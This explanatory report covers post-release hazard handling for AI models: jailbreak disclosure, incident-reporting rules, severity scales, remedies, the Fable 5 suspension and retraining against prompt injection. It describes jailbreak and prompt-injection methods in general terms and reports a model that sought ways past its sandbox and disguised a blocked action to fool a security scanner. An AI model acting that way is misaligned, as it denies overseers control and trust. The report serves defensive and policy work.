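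Secrecy is harder to judge. In conventional cybersecurity, researchers usually keep a flaw private for a limited period, often a few months, and publish once the vendor has had time to repair it. A software patch normally fixes the flaw it was written for, but a jailbreak repaired in one model may still work on another company's model or on an older version, and publishing it gives attackers a pattern to vary. The case for long secrecy is therefore stronger for exact jailbreak prompts than for most software flaws. But the broader NDAs are harder to justify for the same reason, because other companies need to know about jailbreaks that work on their models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the agreements allow researchers to tell them. Their proposal seems to meet both concerns. It would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers notify governments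 and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period.

Anthropic has already done some of this for cyberattacks. After the US government suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a reported cyber jailbreak, the company opened a channel where anyone can submit jailbreaks of that model without an NDA. Researchers receive no payment, but they may report the same flaw to other developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The paper notes that weapons findings remain under the stricter arrangement and attributes the difference to outside pressure, although Anthropic might also consider biological information more dangerous to release.

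Their longer-term proposal is a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. The clearing house would notify every affected developer at once, grade submissions by a common standard instead of leaving that to each company, and publish how long developers take to fix reported problems. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process but cannot make a developer respond.

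### Mindgard's email to Moonshot

Without such a process, a hazard report can go unanswered for weeks. In July 2026, the British security company Mindgard found that it could jailbreak two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24.com, 2026), which relies on BBC reporting, gives Mindgard's chronology. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27, wrote again a week later, and published its findings on September 12, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked for comment in September.

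Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard, and it began an internal review. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. Even if true, this does not answer the finding, because a refusal rate is an average over a set of test requests, whereas an attacker needs only one working method and can use it repeatedly. Refusing 99% of harmful requests gives little protection if the remaining 1% share a technique that anybody can copy.

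It is uncertain how dangerous the answers were. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Mindgard did not establish whether the advice would work. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that a jailbroken model went on to make suggestions on other harmful subjects without being asked. This matters for the repair because it suggests that the jailbreak had disabled more than one narrow refusal. Mindgard also believed that attackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on the machines running it and connect to the internet.

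Because Kimi is an open-weight model, a prompt reply would have been useful mainly for the service that Moonshot hosts itself. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3's release date as July 16 and notes that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27. Mindgard sent its first email on July 27, so if Moonshot kept to its plan, people could already have been downloading copies that no later fix would reach. Reports about an open-weight model are most useful before the weights come out, which is an argument for letting outside researchers test the hosted version first and for answering them quickly.

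### Sharing among developers

Moonshot is also outside the main arrangement through which frontier developers tell each other about hazards. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information on flaws such as jailbreaks, on threats to the models, and on capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, which includes building evaluations and generating synthetic data to retrain their own models where they have known weaknesses.

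According to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and this has helped improve their models. The update does not say how many jailbreaks were exchanged or how quickly recipients acted. A few months earlier, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had said that the details of implementation and use were unclear. The exchange evidently works to some extent, but outsiders have little basis for judging how well.

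The agreement lets companies share information they already have, so it addresses a different problem from the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Independent researchers and xAI are not parties to it. The Forum intends to try sharing information with other frontier developers, which would help most if they included those that publish their models' weights.

### What the law requires developers to report

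Voluntary exchange depends on trust, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. By contrast, reporting incidents to a government lets someone outside the industry see the problem. Two government reporting regimes for frontier models are in force, and a third begins in January 2027. The last row of the table gives the American rule for car makers.

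| Rule | What must have happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
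| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| US vehicle safety rules | The maker has determined that a safety defect exists | 5 working days |

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance, sets the deadlines. These run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. After the first report, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company already understands the cause of an incident. The staged European reports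 largely avoid this problem because the first can be brief and the analysis can follow.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events. The first two are death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so the public will have to rely on anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

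New York's RAISE Act will shorten the time to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

These AI rules would usually not require developers to report a new universal jailbreak if nobody had yet used it to cause harm. Mindgard's discovery, for example, involved no victim, no stolen weights and no deception of the developer. Developers may therefore keep such a discovery to themselves, even though it is the event that most resembles what a functional safety engineer would call a "hazard found in the field".

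Car makers have a broader duty. Once they determine that a vehicle has a safety defect, they must notify the regulator, even if it has not injured anyone, then tell owners and provide a free remedy. They also send the regulator quarterly figures on deaths, injuries, complaints, warranty claims and reports from the field, before anyone has concluded that a defect exists. If complaints about one model's brakes rise unusually, the regulator can open an investigation that the maker would not have started itself. The public can also complain directly to the regulator.

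AI regulators could borrow the quarterly counts used in the vehicle rules, which don't require an official to read a report on every complaint. A frontier developer could report how many reports of universal jailbreaks it had received, how many it had confirmed and how long each had gone unfixed. A regulator could then ask why one company takes ten times as long as another. The figures would need common definitions, and companies with good reporting channels would look worse at first because they would hear about more problems. Counts could be a middle course between detailed mandatory reports and the voluntary channels that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for near misses and early warning signs. The Forum argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025),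 which compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, likewise treats mandatory thresholds, near misses and voluntary channels as separate design choices.

### When a finding does not become a requirement

A finding can be lost even after it reaches the right engineers. Suppose that a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a poison by splitting the request between two languages. The developer adds her prompts to the classifier's training data, and within days the attack stops working. But nobody writes down that the system must withhold such instructions in any mixture of languages. Six months later, another team trains a new checkpoint and a cheaper classifier. The team tests for the requirements it knows about, but it has never opened the bounty platform that holds the researcher's report. The release passes, and the attack works again.

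A written requirement would have prevented this in several ways. It would have described a property of the system instead of a few prompts, so testers could have tried other languages. It would have stayed on record after the people who handled the report left. And someone would have had to check whether it still held during the impact analysis for the new classifier. The software checklist for IEC 61508 includes traceability in the other direction, from each change back to the bug report that caused it.

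The finding may also show that the earlier risk analysis was wrong. If the analysts assumed that attackers write in one language, their estimates for fraud and computer intrusion may depend on the same assumption. Training the model to stop giving the poison answers would not correct those estimates. A developer therefore needs a rule for revising its risk model, which is its account of how a capability could lead to harm and how likely each path is.

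Few AI companies have committed to a process for adding risks discovered after release to their risk models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, one of which was whether the company has such a process. On this criterion, ten of the 12 scored between 0%, meaning the framework does not mention the subject, and 10%, meaning it barely acknowledges it. Meta scored highest, at 75%, because its framework describes adding entirely new kinds of risk and designing new assessments for them. However, Meta's process begins only when a model can enable somebody to carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so a model that helped with half of the steps might not trigger it. No company scored above 10% on a related criterion, whether the results of adversarial testing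 feed into risk models.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents and did not examine internal practice. A company may revise its risk models diligently without having promised to. Some of the frameworks have also changed since the assessment, which covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and xAI issued a new framework in June. Researchers have also given this area less attention. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, review and reporting out of their catalogue of open problems to keep it manageable.

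The new framework from xAI (2026) is much more detailed about finding hazards. It lists automated alerts, reports from employees and users, and public comments on X, and monitoring may extend to software repositories and known malware. xAI promises to conduct a full risk assessment at least once a year and to investigate critical incidents. The framework is less definite about what follows an investigation. After a serious incident, xAI "may" run new evaluations, "may" perform a post-mortem and "may" use it to change its risk management. The company could therefore receive a report through one of its new channels, fix the immediate problem and leave its risk analysis unchanged without departing from the framework.

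California's SB 53 may even encourage this kind of wording. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that writes "we will revise the risk model within 30 days" could be fined for missing the deadline, so it might prefer to write "we may revise it", which sets no deadline.

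## Rating a finding and choosing what to change

Once a developer has confirmed a finding, it has to decide how urgent it is and which layer of the system to change. It can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because there will always be more of them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard a successful prompt is to find or how much harm somebody could do with it, and a developer needs estimates of both before it can set priorities.

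### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. One is capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 means that the output matches a domain expert's work or significantly speeds up such experts, and that misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and only an expert can tell which parts, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

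Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score 0, so a confidential jailbreak becomes more severe if somebody leaks it.

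The assessors then add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Adding is reasonable if the levels are exponential. Suppose that the expected harm is roughly proportional to the product of the four factors. Its logarithm is then a sum:

log(gain × breadth × ease × availability) = log gain + log breadth + log ease + log availability.

Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", but the analogy is loose because nobody has measured these quantities. A jailbreak with no capability gain needs separate treatment. The draft assigns it CJS-0 and stops scoring there, because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero.

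Adding the scores can also mislead, because a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, even though the first may have produced a devastating attack on one widely used program. Partly for this reason, Anthropic lets assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it. Under the draft, they may raise it if, for example, a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer cannot repair the jailbreak soon, or the jailbreak combines with other unrepaired findings to make the total risk materially worse.

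*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

### The same behaviour, two ratings

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component in much of the world's server software. The flaw let attackers run their own code on affected machines and became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that identifies the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool can. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. Anthropic then imagines a present-day model that does the same thing. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated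 CJS-0.

A rating of this kind therefore needs a date, and somebody has to revise it when outside tools change. The same is true of what Anthropic wants its classifiers to block. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find as high-risk and intends to block it. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find as low-risk and expects to allow many of those requests. When a rival releases a better model, some requests move from high-risk to low-risk even though Anthropic hasn't changed the classifier. Engineering safety requirements don't usually depend on competitors' products in this way.

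The moving baseline makes sense for a single developer deciding how to use its engineers' time, because an emergency repair achieves little if attackers can switch to an equally useful tool. But it causes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose jailbreaks for five models all unlock the same capability. Each developer can point to the other four models and score its own finding at zero. If one developer repairs its model, attackers will switch to another, but if all five did, the capability would become harder to obtain. The rating doesn't count this shared benefit. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because once one of them has a capability, nobody can remove that capability from the baseline.

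### The industry framework and the car makers' rating

In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It scores four dimensions from 0 to 3 and also uses a moving baseline (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The dimensions are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery (Kumari, *Explained*). Scope covers both the power and the breadth of the unlocked capability, whereas Anthropic's breadth axis counts only targets and tasks. The Forum plans to test this version on different jailbreaks and invited public comments until December 21, 2026.

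Both scales rate only cyber jailbreaks. Neither would score Mindgard's finding about biological weapons, or the case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, since nobody had jailbroken them. A developer ranking all its findings together would still have to compare these cases by judgement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. These costs can be compared across subjects, but they don't measure what the attacker would gain from the jailbreak.

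Car makers rate hazards without looking at their competitors. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade the severity of the possible injury from S1 to S3; exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault could hurt somebody, from E1 to E4; and controllability, from C1 if the driver or others could easily avoid the harm to C3 if they could hardly avoid it. A table converts the three grades into a safety integrity level from A to D. The result is the same as adding the three numbers, where a total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower totals carry no special safety requirement.

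Steering that suddenly pulls to one side at motorway speed could kill someone (S3), drivers travel at that speed all the time (E4), and few could correct the car in time (C3). The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or level D. If the fault could occur only while the car was towing a trailer, the exposure might be E2, and the total would be 8, or level B. The original fault would still be rated D if every other manufacturer's steering had it too.

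There is a good reason for the difference: an attacker can choose among tools, so the harm that one model adds depends on the alternatives, but a driver whose steering fails has no such choice. A model's own harmful actions are like the steering fault. If an agent deletes a company's database, the loss is just as large even if a rival's agent might have deleted it too. Comparing a model with outside tools is therefore defensible when a developer rates misuse, but would be a mistake when it rates its own agents' behaviour.

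The car rating also includes exposure, which the jailbreak scales only approximate roughly. Discoverability suggests how many people might use a technique, but not how many do. The comparison is also limited because ISO 26262 levels mainly determine how rigorously engineers must design and test a function, while the jailbreak scales are for deciding how fast to respond.

### Why a score doesn't select a remedy

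Both jailbreak scales follow the example of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. Resilient Cyber warns that organisations came to rely on it too heavily. CVSS doesn't account for whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The essay cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and it describes a US government directive that replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that considers more than severity. It also describes a newer score that estimates the probability of exploitation within the next 30 days, which reportedly lets organisations cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work.

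The same jailbreak can be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a disaster in an agent with access to a company's production systems. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses doesn't know how each of them uses it, so customers have to do some of the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

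AI developers are better placed than most software vendors to assess exploitation, because those that keep logs of a hosted model can count how often people have used a technique. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, its most capable general release at the time, so that it could investigate jailbreaks this way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that the policy hurt it with customers.

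Resilient Cyber's author would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, rather than the companies whose models are being assessed. He has a stake in this, as a founding member of a competing scheme at OWASP, a software security nonprofit, but the concern is reasonable. The rule that nobody may lower a calculated level constrains a company less than it seems to if the company also chooses the scores used in the calculation.

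### Six remedies

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) distinguishes mitigations in the model from those in the system around it. Retraining changes the model, a rollback replaces it with an earlier version, and the other remedies in the table leave the weights unchanged. The times listed are rough estimates for a hosted model.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Main side effect | Reversibility |
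|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Minutes to hours | Everyone using the model | Stops all legitimate use | Easy, but users lose work in the meantime |
| Rollback | Hours, if the old version is ready | Hazards that arrived with the latest version | Restores faults that the new version had fixed | Easy |
| System-prompt change | Hours | Products that use that prompt | May change unrelated answers | Easy |
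| Classifier update | Hours for a threshold, days or weeks for new training | Every channel that runs the classifier | Blocks more harmless requests | Easy |
| Access limits | Hours if the developer already knows who its users are | People outside the permitted group | Exclude legitimate users who cannot prove who they are | Easy |
| Retraining the weights | Usually weeks | Wherever the new weights go | May change behaviour on any subject | The old checkpoint can return, along with its hazard |

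A rollback is useful when a recent update has made the model worse, as when OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. It doesn't stop a jailbreak that works on both versions. Changing the system prompt can correct the model's tone or forbid the use of a tool within hours, but business customers often write their own prompts, and an instruction is weak protection against someone trying to make the model ignore it.

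Classifiers suit hazards that are recognisable from a request or an answer. They are less useful when an agent takes a harmful step during an innocent task, because the request contains nothing to block. The quickest remedy in that case is to limit what the agent can access, for example by removing its permission to delete files. Retraining is the only remedy in the table that aims to change what the model tends to do, but it is the slowest and hardest to predict.

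How the rating affects the choice is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a jailbreak causes harm worth 10 units a day if nobody acts. Suspending the model prevents all of it but costs users 50 units a day. A stricter classifier threshold prevents 80% of the harm and costs 3 units in blocked harmless work, so its total daily cost is

0.2 × 10 + 3 = 5.

The stricter threshold is clearly the best choice. If the harm were 1,000 units a day, the total loss would be 203 under the threshold and 50 under suspension. The two losses are equal at 235 units a day, 23.5 times the original harm. If each level on a severity scale were five times as serious as the one below, two levels would differ by a factor of 25, enough to change the answer. An error of two levels could therefore shut down a model unnecessarily or leave a dangerous one running. The calculation also assumes that attackers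 cannot get the same help elsewhere. If they can, suspension causes the same loss but prevents very little harm, which is the best argument for including capability gain in the rating.

A developer can also combine remedies, using a quick one to contain the hazard while it works on a slower and more precise one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also forming a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This is a firmer commitment than xAI's statement that it "may" run new evaluations, but it leaves room for delay because Anthropic sets no deadline for confirming the severity after somebody reports a jailbreak. Anthropic's example of the worst class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power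 grids or banks, whereas a plant operator would have to compensate for a faulty interlock before anybody put a hand under the cover.

### Weights that nobody can recall

None of these remedies affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A car recall also depends on owners bringing in their cars, but most owners want working brakes. With a model, the people who most want an unrepaired copy are those who intend to misuse it.

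Honest users of the old copy can still benefit from a repair. The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers and monitoring may be relevant to developers who build on somebody else's model, and a business that hosts an open-weight model can add both. If it adds nothing, it relies on the safeguards that the original developer trained into the weights, which vary greatly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes how the company Gray Swan tested models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

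### Fable 5, from release to return

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied and went to the public. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using this ability. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the safeguards. Its own testers, outside companies, the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak.

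Anthropic had also deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" lets fewer dangerous requests through, and a minor jailbreak may reach only material that Anthropic would have been willing to release. But it also led users to complain immediately that the model was too restrictive.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

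On paper this was an access limit, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A developer can limit access only as precisely as it can identify its users. If Anthropic had already verified nationality, American customers could have kept the service, although it's debatable whether a nationality rule would have done much to stop misuse.

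Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company later tested other models on the same material and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed routine defensive work and none of Mythos's special abilities. It argued that developers could hardly release new models if such narrow findings justified a recall.

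On Anthropic's later scale, the finding would presumably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. That rating wouldn't independently support Anthropic's position, because the company drafted the scale during and just after a dispute in which it was making the same argument.

Much less of the government's reasoning is on record. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a June 26 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that negotiations had produced "significant progress". He also noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for assessing model security. The article describes Amazon's result as information on how to conduct a cyberattack, which sounds more serious than Anthropic's description. It also discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

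Officials had some reason for concern even if the output was harmless. Anthropic itself described the model behind the safeguards as the most capable in the world at cyberattacks, and somebody had got through the safeguards within days. A severity score measures what a technique has been shown to do, but a government that has just learned of the technique may worry more about what it could do with further work, which takes time to find out. That concern would justify a demand for urgent tests and perhaps a short restriction. It is harder to see how it justified leaving every user without the model for 19 days, when Anthropic could show that older models on the open market did the same work. The government may have had information it didn't publish.

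Most of the evidence that the finding was minor also comes from Anthropic, which chose at least one of the outside experts who examined the report. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an account of Anthropic giving the report to Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, to appraise. She said that Anthropic was not paying her. Willison also quotes the argument that the capability cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. If so, retraining the weights would have been a poor remedy, because it would have made the model worse at the defensive work many people use it for.

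Anthropic instead trained a new classifier for the reported behaviour. It says that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remainder the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That second claim carries a lot of weight. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability

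1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts are not independent, and an account that triggered the classifier 99 times would probably attract attention.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. This is in effect a rollback for a single request, and it is much less disruptive than a refusal. But Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a user might still get from the older model what the classifier had stopped Fable 5 from providing. The arrangement makes sense if the purpose is to withhold abilities that only the newest model has, but it makes little sense if the original finding was dangerous in itself.

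Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applied to the old safeguards, it supports Anthropic's view that the recall was unnecessary at least as much as it supports the repair.

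The government allowed Mythos 5 back first, on June 26, for a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government was relying on who would use it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms were to follow.

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that users had found even the original release too restrictive. Within days, some users were reporting that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The new cyber classifier may not have caused the biology complaints, since Fable 5 had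 limits on that subject from the start. Anthropic later relaxed those limits, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the adjusted biology classifier flags many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. A developer can loosen a classifier once it has better evidence about which requests are harmful, but it would find the same caution much harder to reverse if it had trained it into the model's weights.

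## Retraining the model on what was found

Developers accept the risks of retraining when the hazard comes from the model's own tendencies, as with prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) call the filters around a model brittle and trace the problem to the model itself, which doesn't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it is working on. Filters can catch many attacks that exploit this weakness, but they don't fix it in the model.

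To retrain a model, a developer restates the failure as a general requirement, generates variants of the failure, and sets some aside for testing. It trains the model on the rest, usually mixed with ordinary training data. This produces a candidate checkpoint, which the developer may or may not release.

Two papers from 2024 contain early versions of this procedure. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle used on a family of small models before release. A red team, which attacks a model to find its faults, tested each candidate, the training team turned the findings into new data, and they repeated the cycle. After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on the red team's prompts, though the same team's findings had guided the training. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied repair after release. They assumed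 that a developer had seen one successful example of each of several kinds of jailbreak. They then had a language model write variants of these examples and trained a classifier on them. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions. They warned that this approach may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage. Developers have since put both ideas into production. Anthropic trained a new classifier to repair Fable 5, while Google and OpenAI have used automated attackers to produce material for retraining the weights.

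### Stating the failure

A report from the field describes a single event. For example, it might describe an assistant that forwarded a user's tax documents to a stranger because an email in the inbox contained instructions to do so. A developer could train the model never to forward tax documents in response to an email, but the model would still send a passport scan in response to a calendar invitation. The rule "Be careful with private data" covers both cases, but it is too vague to help trainers much in writing examples.

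*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a useful test for finding the level in between. Two incidents belong to the same failure mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both, and advice such as "be more careful" doesn't count as a mechanism. Treating instructions inside retrieved material as text to process would prevent both the tax leak and the passport leak, so the two leaks belong to the same failure mode. An agent that deletes the wrong folder after misreading its user needs a different fix.

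Somebody has to guess which mechanism would work before trying it, and the guess may be wrong. The main dispute about the model whose internal use OpenAI paused in 2026 is over this guess. OpenAI had trained the model to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their isolated test environment, but this one kept looking for a way round the limits and sometimes found one. It also disguised a blocked action so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to a result that nobody would have approved.

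OpenAI built new evaluations from these incidents, retrained the model, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It gives specifics about only one part of the retraining, which concerned memory. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and training them to remember better produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. If forgetting caused the incidents, the requirement would be something like "an instruction given at the start still applies ten hours later".

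Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, doubts that the model had forgotten it was not supposed to escape, and thinks its goals were overriding its instructions. The scanner incident supports his view, because the model wrote in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was getting round the scanner. Better memory would do little to stop a model that remembers a restriction and tries to get round it anyway. But OpenAI presented memory training as one example of its work on unwanted actions and didn't describe the rest, so Mowshowitz may be criticising only part of the fix.

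Before restoring access, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model in them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

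OpenAI didn't publish how often the model attempted such actions or what share of them the safeguards caught. The replay also mainly tested the monitor. A monitor can catch more misaligned actions while the model attempts just as many, so the result doesn't show how much the retraining achieved. OpenAI also acknowledges that the replays are imperfect reconstructions and that the model may behave differently each time. If it took a harmful action in 20% of runs, there would still be about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of ten harmless replays in a row.

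### Variants and held-back examples

An engineer can check a repaired interlock by repeating the test it failed, but a model can learn the test. If a developer trains the model on the reported prompt and then tests it on the same prompt, a pass may mean only that the model has learned that wording.

Training on generated variants makes this less likely. When Peng and colleagues trained their classifier only on the observed jailbreaks, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generated variants of each kind. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though not consistently. But generated variants tend to resemble the example they came from, so a thousand of them may cover only a small part of the hazard.

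Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 2.5 shows how a developer can build a more varied training set. Shi and colleagues studied prompt injections meant to make the model send out private information, such as the user's passport number. They created many realistic conversations with different tools, histories and types of private data, then used attack software to write thousands of injected instructions that worked. To get an example of correct behaviour for each one, they added a warning to the prompt against revealing private information and kept only the answers in which the model ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.

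The researchers also used different tools in the training and test sets. They trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that exploited its email tool but none that exploited its calendar tool. They then ran new attacks against the finished model. Two of the attack methods, TAP and Actor-Critic, write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search assembles strings of random-looking text.

| Tool exploited | Attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
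|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held back) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held back) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held back) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

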